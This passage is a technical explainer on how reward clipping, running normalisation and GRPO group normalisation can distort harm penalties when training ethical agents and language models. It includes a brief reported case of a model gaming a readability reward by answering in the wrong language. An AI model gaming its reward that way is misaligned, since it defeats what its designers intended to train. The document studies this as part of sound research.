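The rules refer to facts, such as someone being in the water, but not to how likely each outcome is. Dargasz tested the agent in a version of the world where a collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time and anyone in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 conflicts between rescuing someone and not pushing anyone, the agent made 761 rescues and pushed 456 people into the river. With a 30% chance of drowning per step, it made 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. If the bridge would have cleared after one step, waiting would have meant about 76 fewer rescues in the first case and 124 fewer in the second,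 and would have avoided most of the pushes.

Dargasz acknowledges this insensitivity as a limitation but also sees an advantage in it. With a weighted sum, an increase in the chance of drowning from 10% to 11% might change the agent's behaviour, although the difference has little moral significance. But anyone who thinks the odds matter must let the behaviour change at some point. A designer can choose that point deliberately or let it follow from unchecked numbers.

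The fixed order of rules carried over to new maps, but the skills needed to follow the rules did not. When people fell in at one of the bridges instead of the original place, the reason-based agent made 99 rescues in 396 episodes with someone in the water, and a weighted agent made 61 in 791. When a person stood on the right bridge instead of blocking the left one, the reason-based agent pushed people off in 438 of 1,000 episodes. The weighted agent did so in 195, though it also completed fewer than half of its deliveries.

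The reason-based agent was easier to repair. It needed one new network after the first change and two after the second, while the weighted agent needed a new weight and complete retraining each time. The weight rose from 1.95 to 2.2 in one case and to 2.49 in the other. On a nine-by-nine grid with four people, the reason-based agent trained successfully, but the weight calculation had not finished after two hours. Dargasz adds that the procedure for computing the weight requires every action to have a single, certain result, although the existence theorem has no such restriction. A real park is far larger than these grids, and nobody knows all its probabilities.

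A filter still depends on numbers, because the network that guards the bridge learned from rewards and blocks any action with a risk score above 0.8. Designers also have to train the delivery network with the filter switched on. When Dargasz left it off during training, the robot learned a route across a blocked bridge and then made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes with the filter on.

### Moral theories without a common scale

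So far each moral reward has come from one source. A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right, and the theories' rewards may be in units that nobody can convert into each other. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, looked for ways to train an agent in this situation. Each theory has a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it. The obvious way to combine the theories, multiplying each one's rewards by its credence and adding them up, gives a result that depends on the units.

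Suppose the designer is 90% confident in a theory that counts welfare and 10% confident in one that forbids endangering people. Under the first theory, a harmful short cut scores 10, the safe road 8 and staying at the depot 0. Under the second, they score −1,000, 0 and 0. Weighted by the designer's confidence in each theory, the scores add up to −91 for the short cut, 7.2 for the safe road and 0 for the depot, so the robot should take the safe road. If the −1,000 is changed to −1, the second theory still ranks the options in the same order, but the short cut's total rises to 8.9, so the robot should take the short cut.

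Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not its units. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode and spends it for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn to vote tactically against each other. A theory that only slightly prefers one action may spend its whole budget on it, so a reasonable compromise that is no theory's favourite cannot win. A theory also gets no more influence in an episode where more is at stake for it. Ecoffet and Lehman often found it difficult to reach a stable outcome.

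Their other method, variance voting, replaces tactical votes with each theory's estimates of the value of every action. It subtracts the theory's average across the actions from each estimate, then divides by a measure of how widely the estimates spread. In the example, the welfare theory then scores the short cut 0.46 higher than the safe road, and the other theory scores the safe road 2.12 higher than the short cut, whether it started with −1,000 or −1. With a credence of 90% in the welfare theory and 10% in the other, the short cut wins by 0.42 to 0.21. The safe road wins once the second theory has a credence of about 18%. In longer tasks the method averages the spread over the states the agent visits, so a theory has more influence in states where its values differ more than usual between actions.

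Options that nobody would choose can change the result of variance voting. Suppose the robot could also drive into a pond, which the welfare theory rates at −100 and the other theory at 0. The welfare theory's values now spread much more widely, so its normalised preference for the short cut shrinks from 0.46 to 0.04. The safe road then wins at the original credences, although the ratings of the original three options haven't changed. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from economics, makes such flaws hard to avoid. It implies that any deterministic voting rule that ignores irrelevant options, and never picks an action when every theory prefers another, must let one theory determine every choice.

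### The case for a single reward

Ecoffet and Lehman show that if the spreads settle during training, variance voting is equivalent to training on one reward, a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread. Variance voting therefore offers a principled way to choose the weights, but the agent still learns from a single number.

A single reward can also express a limit on violations per episode, which a constant penalty cannot. Singh and colleagues did this by rewarding the agent at each step with the change in its score. If the courier robot has earned 20 and already used its budget of one violation, a second violation brings a reward of about −21, and later deliveries bring almost nothing. The agent also has to observe its running totals, because the penalty for a violation depends on them. Without discounting, these rewards add up exactly to the score.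 With a γ of 0.99 they don't quite, which shifted returns by up to 3 or 4 points.

A single reward also works with any standard training method, and it lets the agent account for how likely each outcome is, which the reason-based agent's rules do not. If only the average number of violations matters, fixed weights may do no worse than more complicated methods. Singh and colleagues found that all the methods they tested reached about the same trade-off between average return and average violations.

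The remaining objection concerns what the number can express. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that good and bad come in degrees while right and wrong do not. A reward can make one action better than another, but it does not mark the point at which an action becomes wrong. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, add that a single number can hide trade-offs between values, though they also find fixed rules brittle in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations. They leave open whether any agent of this kind can ultimately avoid reducing its ethical guidance to one number, and suggest that if it cannot, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself. The hidden trade-offs are easier to deal with, because a designer can train the robot on the sum and still count injuries and deliveries separately when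 she tests it.

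## What do clipping and running normalisation do to the weight of a harm?

Training code can change the penalty a designer has worked out for an injury. Many training programs rescale rewards, or clip them by capping their magnitude, before the agent learns from them. Dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, as the invariance proof showed. Clipping can change the best policy, and a moral penalty is often the reward with the largest magnitude.

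### Why training code limits rewards

Many training methods use a neural network to estimate values. Each update compares the network's estimate with a target, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error, and a larger error changes the network more. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, worked out that doubling the targets in plain gradient descent quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers. A step size that suits rewards of 1 can therefore be far too large for rewards of 1,000.

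This became a practical problem when researchers wanted one program to learn many tasks with the same settings. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play a variety of Atari games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The highest possible total ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*). Mnih and colleagues dealt with these differences by clipping rewards, so that DQN treated every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1.

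### Clipping to the range from −1 to 1

The same rule would change the courier robot's table as follows:

| Event | Designer's reward | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a parcel | +10 | +1 |
| Trampling a flowerbed | −1 | −1 |
| Injuring a pedestrian | −100 | −1 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a trip carries a probability p of injury, and the injury and the delivery fall on different steps. Ignoring discounting, the trip is now worth 1 − p, so the robot should accept any risk of injury below 100%, up from a limit of 10% before. Raising the penalty to 1,000 or 10,000 makes no difference, because the code still turns it into −1.

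If the injury and the delivery happen on the same step, the code clips their sum, 10 − 100 = −90, to −1. The trip is then worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so the threshold is 50%. Whether the two events share a step has no moral significance, but here it affects how much danger the robot should tolerate.

Clipping increases the weight of flowerbeds relative to pedestrians. After clipping, the penalty for trampling a flowerbed is 1 and the expected penalty for a 50% risk of injury is 0.5, so a robot that maximises the clipped reward would endanger the pedestrian to spare the flowers.

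Clipping also breaks the equivalence between some reward functions. Adding 200 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a never-ending task, but clipping then turns every reward into 1, so all policies have the same return. If potential-based shaping splits the injury's penalty of 100 into two penalties of about 50 on consecutive steps, clipping turns each into −1 and the injury counts twice. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that an agent with clipped rewards typically maximises how often it is rewarded instead of the sum of its rewards.

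DQN also clipped the temporal-difference errors to the same range, and this alone can hide a rare harm. Suppose the designer leaves the rewards unclipped, and a trip ends with +10 in 85% of cases and −90 in the 15% that involve an injury. The average is −5, so the robot should stay at the depot. During training, each good trip raises the estimate and each injury lowers it. With clipped errors, an injury lowers the estimate no more than an error of 1 would. The estimate then settles at about +9.8, and it stays positive until the risk of injury reaches 50%.

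A designer who knows about the clipping can preserve the trade-off ratio by dividing all the rewards by 100 before clipping. A delivery then earns 0.1, a flowerbed −0.01 and an injury −1, all within the clipping range. But deliveries now produce very small errors, so the robot may learn about them slowly unless the optimiser compensates.

### Atari games with and without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether an agent could do without clipping. They trained three versions of Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. One clipped rewards and errors as before, another clipped neither, and the third replaced clipping with a method they called Pop-Art.

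Pop-Art leaves the rewards alone and normalises the targets. It keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network to predict

(target − μ) / σ.

To recover the value in the original units, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ. New data keep changing μ and σ, which would alter every estimate the network has already learned. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same time to keep the recovered values the same. If σ doubles, for example, Pop-Art halves the last layer's weights, and an injury worth −100 keeps that value.

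"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" reports the typical size of the gradient in each game. Across 95% of the games, these sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art. The paper concludes that no single step size could work for all the games without one of the two methods.

After training, each agent played every game 100 times. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards got the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet, although ghosts are worth far more points. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. It also scored much higher in Centipede and Gopher, and in Frostbite it raised the score from less than half the human level to near it.

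In some other games, Pop-Art scored lower than clipping. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to a discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to about a dozen seconds of foresight. Pop-Art also scored substantially lower in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

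Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the mean difference was +34 points but the median was +0.4, so a few large gains account for most of the improvement.

Clipping works well on Atari because in many of the games a player can do well by collecting rewards often, whatever their size. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Return-based Scaling*, and add that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. A moral penalty resembles the games where clipping fails, since the designer wants one rare event to outweigh many common ones. Good average scores on Atari are therefore weak evidence that clipping is safe for the courier robot.

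### A rare penalty of a million points

The Atari game Asterix contains a very large, rare penalty. Its score counter has six digits and resets to zero at 1,000,000, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. With clipped rewards, the agent receives only −1 for the reset.

Pop-Art keeps the penalty but has to cope with the shock. It updates μ and σ before it updates the network, which limits how extreme a normalised target can be. If the newest target has a weight of β in the running statistics, the normalised target can never be further from 0 than

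√((1 − β)/β).

With β at 0.0001, the limit is about 100, even for a penalty of a million. But when Schaul and colleagues ran Pop-Art on Asterix, its scale jumped after each reset and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed.

Their own method, return-based scaling, divides the temporal-difference errors by a number σ and leaves rewards and targets in their original units. They calculate σ from

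σ² = variance of the rewards + variance of γ × average squared return.

The discount factor varies in this formula because it counts as 0 on the last step of an episode. The statistics cover all the agent's experience since training began, so a single reset moves σ much less than Pop-Art's recent averages. Training on Asterix stayed stable.

Across all 57 games, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single set of value estimates. Schaul and colleagues think the Adam optimiser was already correcting for scale. They then gave the agent ten sets of estimates that shared one network, one for each combination of five discount factors and clipped or unclipped rewards. Scaling greatly improved this agent's performance, because without it the errors differed in size by a factor of 100 or more and some estimates dominated the learning. They ran each game only once,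 but the effect was large on every overall measure.

The version with ten sets of estimates is relevant to a designer who keeps task and moral rewards apart and trains one network to estimate both. Dividing each kind of error by its own σ lets the network learn to estimate both. If the agent then adds the two estimates in their original units, the ethical weight still has the effect the designer intended. If she normalises the two rewards separately before adding them, she changes that effect.

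### Dividing by a running standard deviation

PPO, the training algorithm mentioned earlier, usually comes with a different treatment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined a standard version of the code, from OpenAI's Baselines library, and found nine additions that the original paper on PPO barely described or left out. Two of them change the rewards. The code first keeps a rolling discounted sum of past rewards:

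Rₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + rₜ.

It divides each new reward by the standard deviation of all the values of R so far. Then it clips the result, usually to the range from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10. (This is separate from the clipping PPO is known for, which limits how far one update can change an action's probability.)

The code doesn't subtract the mean from the rewards. This is better for tasks that end, because subtracting a constant from each step's reward would change how much the agent gains from ending an episode early.

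Suppose the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is 10. The reward for a delivery becomes 10/5 = 2, and the reward for a flowerbed becomes −1/5 = −0.2. The reward for an injury becomes −100/5 = −20, which the code clips to −10. The trip is then worth 2 − 10p, so the threshold for p rises from 10% to 20%. The flowerbed keeps its ratio to the delivery because neither reward reaches the limit.

Clipping causes all of this change. Without it, a delivery would be worth 2 and an injury −20, so the ratio would still be ten. In the designer's units, the largest possible penalty is the clipping limit times the standard deviation, which here is 10 × 5 = 50.

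The limit can vary a good deal from task to task. For one variant of PPO, Engstrom and colleagues chose settings by systematic search, including a limit of 2.5 for one simulated robot and 30 for another. With a standard deviation of 5, a limit of 2.5 would raise the courier robot's threshold to 80%, while a limit of 30 would leave it at 10%. They chose these settings for high scores on walking tasks, which didn't involve weighing a rare injury against a delivery.

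### A safer robot with a weaker penalty

The standard deviation depends on the robot's own behaviour, so the weight of an injury can change during training. Suppose the robot delivers a parcel every fifteen steps, γ is 0.99 and the limit is 10. If injuries happen at random and don't interrupt the deliveries, we can calculate the standard deviation for different rates of injury:

| Injuries | Standard deviation | An injury counts as | Accepted risk per delivery |
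|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 22.6 | −100 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 7.7 | −77 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 steps | 3.7 | −37 | 27% |
| None | 2.9 | −29 | 34% |

While the robot is still clumsy, injuries cause most of the variation in its rewards. The standard deviation is then large enough that dividing by it brings the −100 penalty within the clipping limit. As injuries become rarer, the standard deviation falls, the code clips more of the penalty, and the robot can be expected to accept a higher risk. A designer who checks the penalty early in training would find it unclipped.

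The table assumes that the statistics reflect the robot's current behaviour. If the code instead averages over the whole run, early injuries keep the standard deviation high for longer, so the penalty weakens more slowly. The weakening also need not continue indefinitely, because a robot that starts taking more risks will injure more people, which raises the standard deviation again.

Even without clipping, a changing divisor rescales all rewards over time, so the value network has to keep relearning its estimates. At any one moment the divisor leaves every trade-off ratio unchanged, but the scale still matters if the objective includes a KL penalty. If a safe and a harmful answer start out equally likely, the safe one's reward is 20 higher and the penalty's coefficient β is 1, then increasing the divisor from 5 to 10 raises the harmful answer's share under the best policy from about 1.8%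 to 12%.

### How much the scaling helps

Rescaling rewards seems to help on simulated robots. Engstrom and colleagues trained a humanoid and a two-legged walker with all sixteen combinations of four of the nine additions, and chose the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling was one of three additions needed to reach the highest returns. In a separate comparison on three robots, PPO with its usual additions scored 17% to 20% higher than PPO without them.

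Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) found in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that reward scaling alone more than doubled the average return on the same three robots, a larger effect than Engstrom and colleagues found. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the plain version of PPO separately, which may explain part of the difference.

Hsu and colleagues got the same performance by dividing all rewards by a constant. They suspect that scaling helps by bringing the rewards to about the same size as the value network's first estimates, though they say that this needs more work. If they are right, the divisor doesn't have to change with the robot's behaviour. A constant divisor preserves the ratios between rewards and doesn't drift, and on these tasks the designer loses no performance by using one.

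The evidence for clipping is much weaker. Engstrom and colleagues left reward clipping out of the sixteen combinations they tested because they lacked the computing power to test everything. Their results support the division, which doesn't change the trade-off ratio, but they don't show whether PPO needs the clipping that follows it. A designer who uses ready-made code should therefore check whether it clips rewards and at what limit, then record how often the injury penalty reaches that limit during training.

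### Clipped scores for language models

Reward scaling helped less in an early study of language models. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The training curves looked much the same whether or not they divided rewards by a running standard deviation.

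They found that stricter limits made training more stable. These limits apply to a normalised score:

clip((reward − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ).

Subtracting the mean is less of a concern here than in the courier robot's trips, because the reward model scores each answer once, as a whole. The limit δ matters more. One tested setting was 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 76% of answers lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, and all of these receive either the highest or the lowest possible reward. A slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one may then get the same reward.

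The limit also caps how far the reward can shift the policy against a KL penalty. With δ at 0.3, the rewards of any two answers can differ by at most 0.6. If β is 1, the odds of a dangerous answer under the best policy are still at least 55% of its odds under the reference model, however low the reward model scores it. A smaller β allows a larger reduction, but equally for every answer at the lower limit.

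Zheng and colleagues recommend a relaxed limit together with other restraints on the model. Their final recipe normalises and clips rewards using past statistics, then adds a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts in English, human raters preferred the resulting model's answer 62% of the time and the answer from the model before reinforcement learning 5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Clipping clearly didn't stop the model from learning to avoid harmful answers. But this comparison counts how often an answer was better, so it can't reveal whether the model avoids grave harms more reliably than minor ones. (Later methods often normalise scores among several answers to the same prompt, which affects penalties in another way.)

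### Squashing rewards with a logarithm

A logarithm offers a gentler way to shrink large numbers. Sullivan and colleagues studied a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

It barely changes numbers near 0, shrinks large ones a lot and, unlike clipping, always keeps their order. If a designer applies it to the courier robot's rewards, a delivery becomes 2.4, a flowerbed −0.69 and an injury −4.6. The trade-off ratio falls from 10 to about 1.9, and the threshold rises to 52%.

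A much larger penalty can in principle restore the threshold of 10%. The squashed penalty has to be ten times 2.4, or about 24, which corresponds to an original penalty of about 26 billion.

DreamerV3, a training method from 2023 in which the agent learns a model of its environment, uses symlog differently. It leaves the rewards in the return as they are and squashes the targets for the value network. When the program needs a value, it applies the inverse function to the network's output:

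symexp(x) = sign(x) × (exp(|x|) − 1).

The network represents a guaranteed return of −100 as −4.6, which is converted back to −100 outside the network. The trade-off ratio therefore stays the same as long as outcomes are certain.

When returns are uncertain, averaging the squashed returns and then inverting the squashing function does not give the true average. For the trip that returns +10 in 85% of cases and −90 in the rest, the squashed returns are 2.40 and −4.51. A network trained to minimise squared error learns their average, 1.36, which the inverse function turns into +2.9. The true average is −5. By this estimate, the trip stays worthwhile until the risk of injury reaches 35%. Pop-Art avoids the error because it only shifts and divides returns, so their average converts back correctly.

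How much the error matters depends on the training method. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate would go on the trip. PPO calculates its advantages partly from the rewards it has received and partly from the network's estimates of what comes later. The received rewards still contain the full −100, so the error has less influence, but it still has some. A network can instead predict how likely each range of returns is, rather than a single number. Converting each range back to the original units before averaging then removes this source of error.

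Sullivan and colleagues added symlog and several other techniques from DreamerV3 to PPO and tested them on the 57 Atari games. The additions made little difference when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, they recovered most of the performance that PPO otherwise loses, and symlog contributed by far the most. PPO with clipping alone still scored slightly higher. On 35 simulated control tasks whose rewards were already well scaled, the additions made PPO slightly worse.

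DreamerV3 divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, averaged over recent batches, instead of by their standard deviation. If fewer than 5% of returns include an injury, the size of the injury penalty barely affects this distance. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 then makes it ten times as large relative to deliveries, as the designer would expect, unless a later step clips it.

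## What happens to harm penalties when rewards are normalised within a group of answers?

PPO's running standard deviation mixes rewards from many different situations. Developers of language models now often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes new statistics for every prompt. The method samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and gives answer i the advantage

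Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a model for mathematics. It uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so developers do not need to train a critic.

Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves these advantages unchanged. The invariance proof shows that a similar change is harmless, provided the same multiplier applies to all the rewards the model ever receives. But GRPO uses a different multiplier for each group, and a large harm penalty can determine that multiplier.

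### One harmful answer among four

Suppose a customer asks the courier robot's language model for the fastest way to the station, and the model gives four answers. A useful answer gets a reward of 1, an unhelpful but harmless one gets 0, and one that sends people into danger gets a penalty of either 1 or 100.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
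| 1, 1, 1, −100 | −24.25 | 43.7 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1, 0, 0, −100 | −24.75 | 43.4 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.57, −1.73 |
| −100, −100, −100, −100 | −100 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers. Some programs divide by one less, which shrinks all the advantages in a group of four by 13%.)

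The first two rows have the same advantages, so the gravity of the harm has disappeared. To see why, let h be the share of harmful answers and D the gap between their reward and everyone else's. A harmful answer lies (1 − h)D below the mean, and the standard deviation is D√(h(1 − h)). D cancels, which leaves

advantage of a harmful answer = −√((1 − h)/h).

If one answer in four is harmful and the other three score equally, the harmful answer's normalised reward is −√3, or about −1.73, whatever the size of the penalty. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalising a group of only two answers preserves only which one scored higher.

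When the harmless answers earn different rewards, a larger penalty mainly shrinks the differences between their normalised rewards, which is not what the designer wanted. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lowers the harmful answer's normalised reward only from −1.41 to −1.73, the lowest possible in a group of four. It also cuts the useful answer's lead over the unhelpful ones from 1.41 to 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing about being useful from a group that contains a grave harm.

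In the last row, every answer is harmful and every advantage is zero. Four safe answers with equal rewards would also have advantages of zero. Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in such cases.

### What the division keeps and what it changes

The division preserves the designer's ratios between reward gaps within a group, but changes how much each group counts relative to the others. In the fourth row, the harmful answer is 2.30 below the unhelpful ones, 100 times the useful answer's lead of 0.023.

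Suppose a model suggests routes. On most requests, a short cut is harmless and scores 1 more than the safe road, but on a few it leads through a playground and scores 100 less. If each group contains two short cuts and two safe roads, normalisation gives the short cuts an advantage of +1 on an ordinary request and −1 on a dangerous one. If the model cannot tell these requests apart, the original rewards favour the safe road once about 1% of requests are dangerous, but GRPO keeps training the model to suggest short cuts until the share reaches 50%. A model that learns to recognise the dangerous requests avoids this problem, because the advantage has the correct sign for each kind of request.

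Chance can have a similar effect within a single prompt or starting position. Roboticists also use GRPO, and a delivery robot could be trained on groups of two trips and two stays at the depot. A trip earns 10, or −90 if it injures someone, and staying earns 0. In a group without injuries, trips lead by 10 on average, which becomes 2 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one injury, trips trail by 40, which becomes 0.98. The group with an injury should count four times as much as the one without, but it counts about half as much. Averaged over many groups, the updates favour trips whenever the risk of injury is below 38%, although the designer's rewards favour them only below 10%.

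Larger groups reduce the error because their standard deviations vary less from group to group. With eight trips and eight stays, the threshold is about 20%.

The division also has an effect that a designer might welcome. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what the method maximises when every answer simply succeeds or fails. If p is the success rate on a prompt, the quantity is 2 arcsin √p for very large groups, so a small improvement in p counts in proportion to

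1/√(p(1 − p)).

This weight is 2 when half the answers are safe and about 10 when 99% are, so the same small reduction in harm counts about five times as much on the safer prompt. In practice, though, when only 1% of answers are harmful, about 85% of groups of sixteen contain no harmful answer and contribute nothing.

### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Murphy describes this version, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), as a fix for the extra weight that the division gives to very easy and very hard prompts, where a small standard deviation can also make the gradients unstable. With this version, the harmful answer gets −75.75 and the others 25.25 in the second row of the table, compared with −1.5 and 0.5 in the first row. These values again reflect how severe the harm is, and the threshold in the delivery example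 returns to 10%.

It also brings back the problems of scale. One dangerous prompt can dominate an update, and the size of the rewards again matters relative to the KL penalty. A reward with a small range may also have too little effect on training, as happened in an experiment by NVIDIA researchers.

### Normalising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined what GRPO does when developers add several rewards together. With two rewards of 0 or 1 each, an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. In a group of two answers, the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. (These figures use the sample standard deviation; with the population version they would be −1 and 1.) If one reward is for speed and the other for safety, an answer that is both fast and safe therefore gets the same advantage, when paired with an answer that is neither, as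 one that is only fast.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

An answer that wins on both rewards now gets 1.4142, and one that wins on a single reward gets 0.7071. GDPO then rescales the sums using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. These are the same for every prompt, so this step does not change the prompts' relative weights.

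With equal weights, GDPO finds no signal in three answers that all have a total of 1 if the first two earn it from one reward and the third from the other. Each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards, so its two normalised advantages are equal and opposite, and they cancel when added. Liu and colleagues also claim, wrongly, that GDPO finds a signal in this case. Any method that ends with a sum still loses some information.

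They first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a language model has to call the right software functions. One reward, 0 or 1, checked the format of the answer, and the other ran from −3 to 3 and checked whether the calls were correct. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
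| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation left accuracy almost unchanged but stopped the model from learning the format at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The difference in reward range may have contributed, since correctness could vary by 6 points and format by only 1. When rewards are divided by the standard deviation, a group whose answers differ only in format still produces full-sized advantages. A designer who removes the division to preserve a penalty of 100 should check whether the model still learns from the smaller rewards.

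On mathematics problems, models were rewarded for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). GDPO usually beat GRPO here too. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on AIME, a hard competition, and went over the limit in 91.5% of its answers. After training with GDPO, it scored 29.4% and went over the limit in 6.5% of answers, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% after training with GRPO. GDPO therefore shortened the model's answers without the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused.

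### Weights that barely matter, and conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues then tested whether changing a reward's weight changes what the model prioritises. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that staying short is much easier than being correct, so the model learns to earn the easy reward first at almost any weight.

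Making one reward conditional on the other worked better. In this version the model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct:

length reward = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, otherwise 0.

With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the weight of the conditional reward then steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a designer would expect.

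These rewards concerned length and correctness. The other experiments added rewards based on format and bugs, but none concerned morals. The finding suggests that modestly changing the weight on an ethical reward may have little effect. However, injuries are rarer than overlong answers, so a penalty for injury may respond differently.

A designer could reward the courier robot for a delivery only if nobody gets hurt. If she keeps the penalty of 100, the threshold falls only to 9.1%, as it does when an injury ends the trip. If she drops the penalty, a trip that injures someone earns 0, the same as staying at the depot. In a group with one safe delivery, two stays and one injury, GRPO then gives the safe delivery 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. The condition prevents the robot from earning a reward for a harmful delivery, but without a penalty, training discourages injuring someone no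 more than it discourages staying at the depot.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a safety score by a format score of 0 or 1 during safety training. An answer that breaks the required format or turns into nonsense gets a total of 0, however safe it is. Multiplying scores needs care if the safety score can be negative, because garbling an unsafe answer that scores −1 would raise its reward to 0.

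### What separate normalisation costs a rare harm

Normalising the moral reward on its own removes the size of the penalty completely. Take a group of sixteen answers in which some cause a harm and the rest do not:

| Harmful answers | Advantage of a harmful answer | Advantage of the rest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.87 | 0.26 | 4.13 |
| 4 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 0 | none left | none |

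The table is the same whether the penalty is 1 or 10,000, so a lone trampled flowerbed and a lone injury both get −3.87. The designer can express how bad the harm is only through a weight applied after the normalisation.

Even that weight does not keep the trade-off between task reward and harm constant. If half of the sixteen answers earn the task reward, the gap in their task advantages is 2. With an ethical weight of 10, a single harmful answer in the group loses 41.3 relative to a harmless one, about 21 times the task gap. If eight answers are harmful, each loses 20, ten times the gap. Harm therefore counts for more when it is rare in the group, an effect that may be acceptable but that the designer did not choose.

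Harms of different severity need separate rewards with separate weights. If trampling a flowerbed and injuring someone count under the same moral reward, then in a group with one trampled flowerbed and no injuries, the trampling receives the full −3.87 times the weight meant for injuries. Normalisation can also magnify trivial differences in a safety score. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which separate normalisation turns random variation of 0.05 into advantages of 1.41, enough to reverse the order of two answers.

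*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same separate normalisation earlier, without GDPO's weights or its batch step. It proved that multiplying any one of the rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the order of the answers. This is useful when the scale of a reward is arbitrary, as it often is for a learned reward model. But a designer chooses an ethical weight on purpose, and if they apply it by multiplying the moral reward by 1,000 before MO-GRPO normalises it, the weight has no effect.

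They accept this because ordinary GRPO mostly follows whichever reward varies most. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlation with the advantage is 0.20 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Under MO-GRPO both are 0.71. In one experiment they trained a small model to translate English into Japanese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. GRPO taught it to avoid difficult Japanese words, to the point that in one example it answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model then judged each trained version against the untrained model. It preferred the MO-GRPO version 69% of the time, the Dr. GRPO version 43% and the GRPO version 36%. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, did not solve the problem because the more variable reward still dominated the sum.

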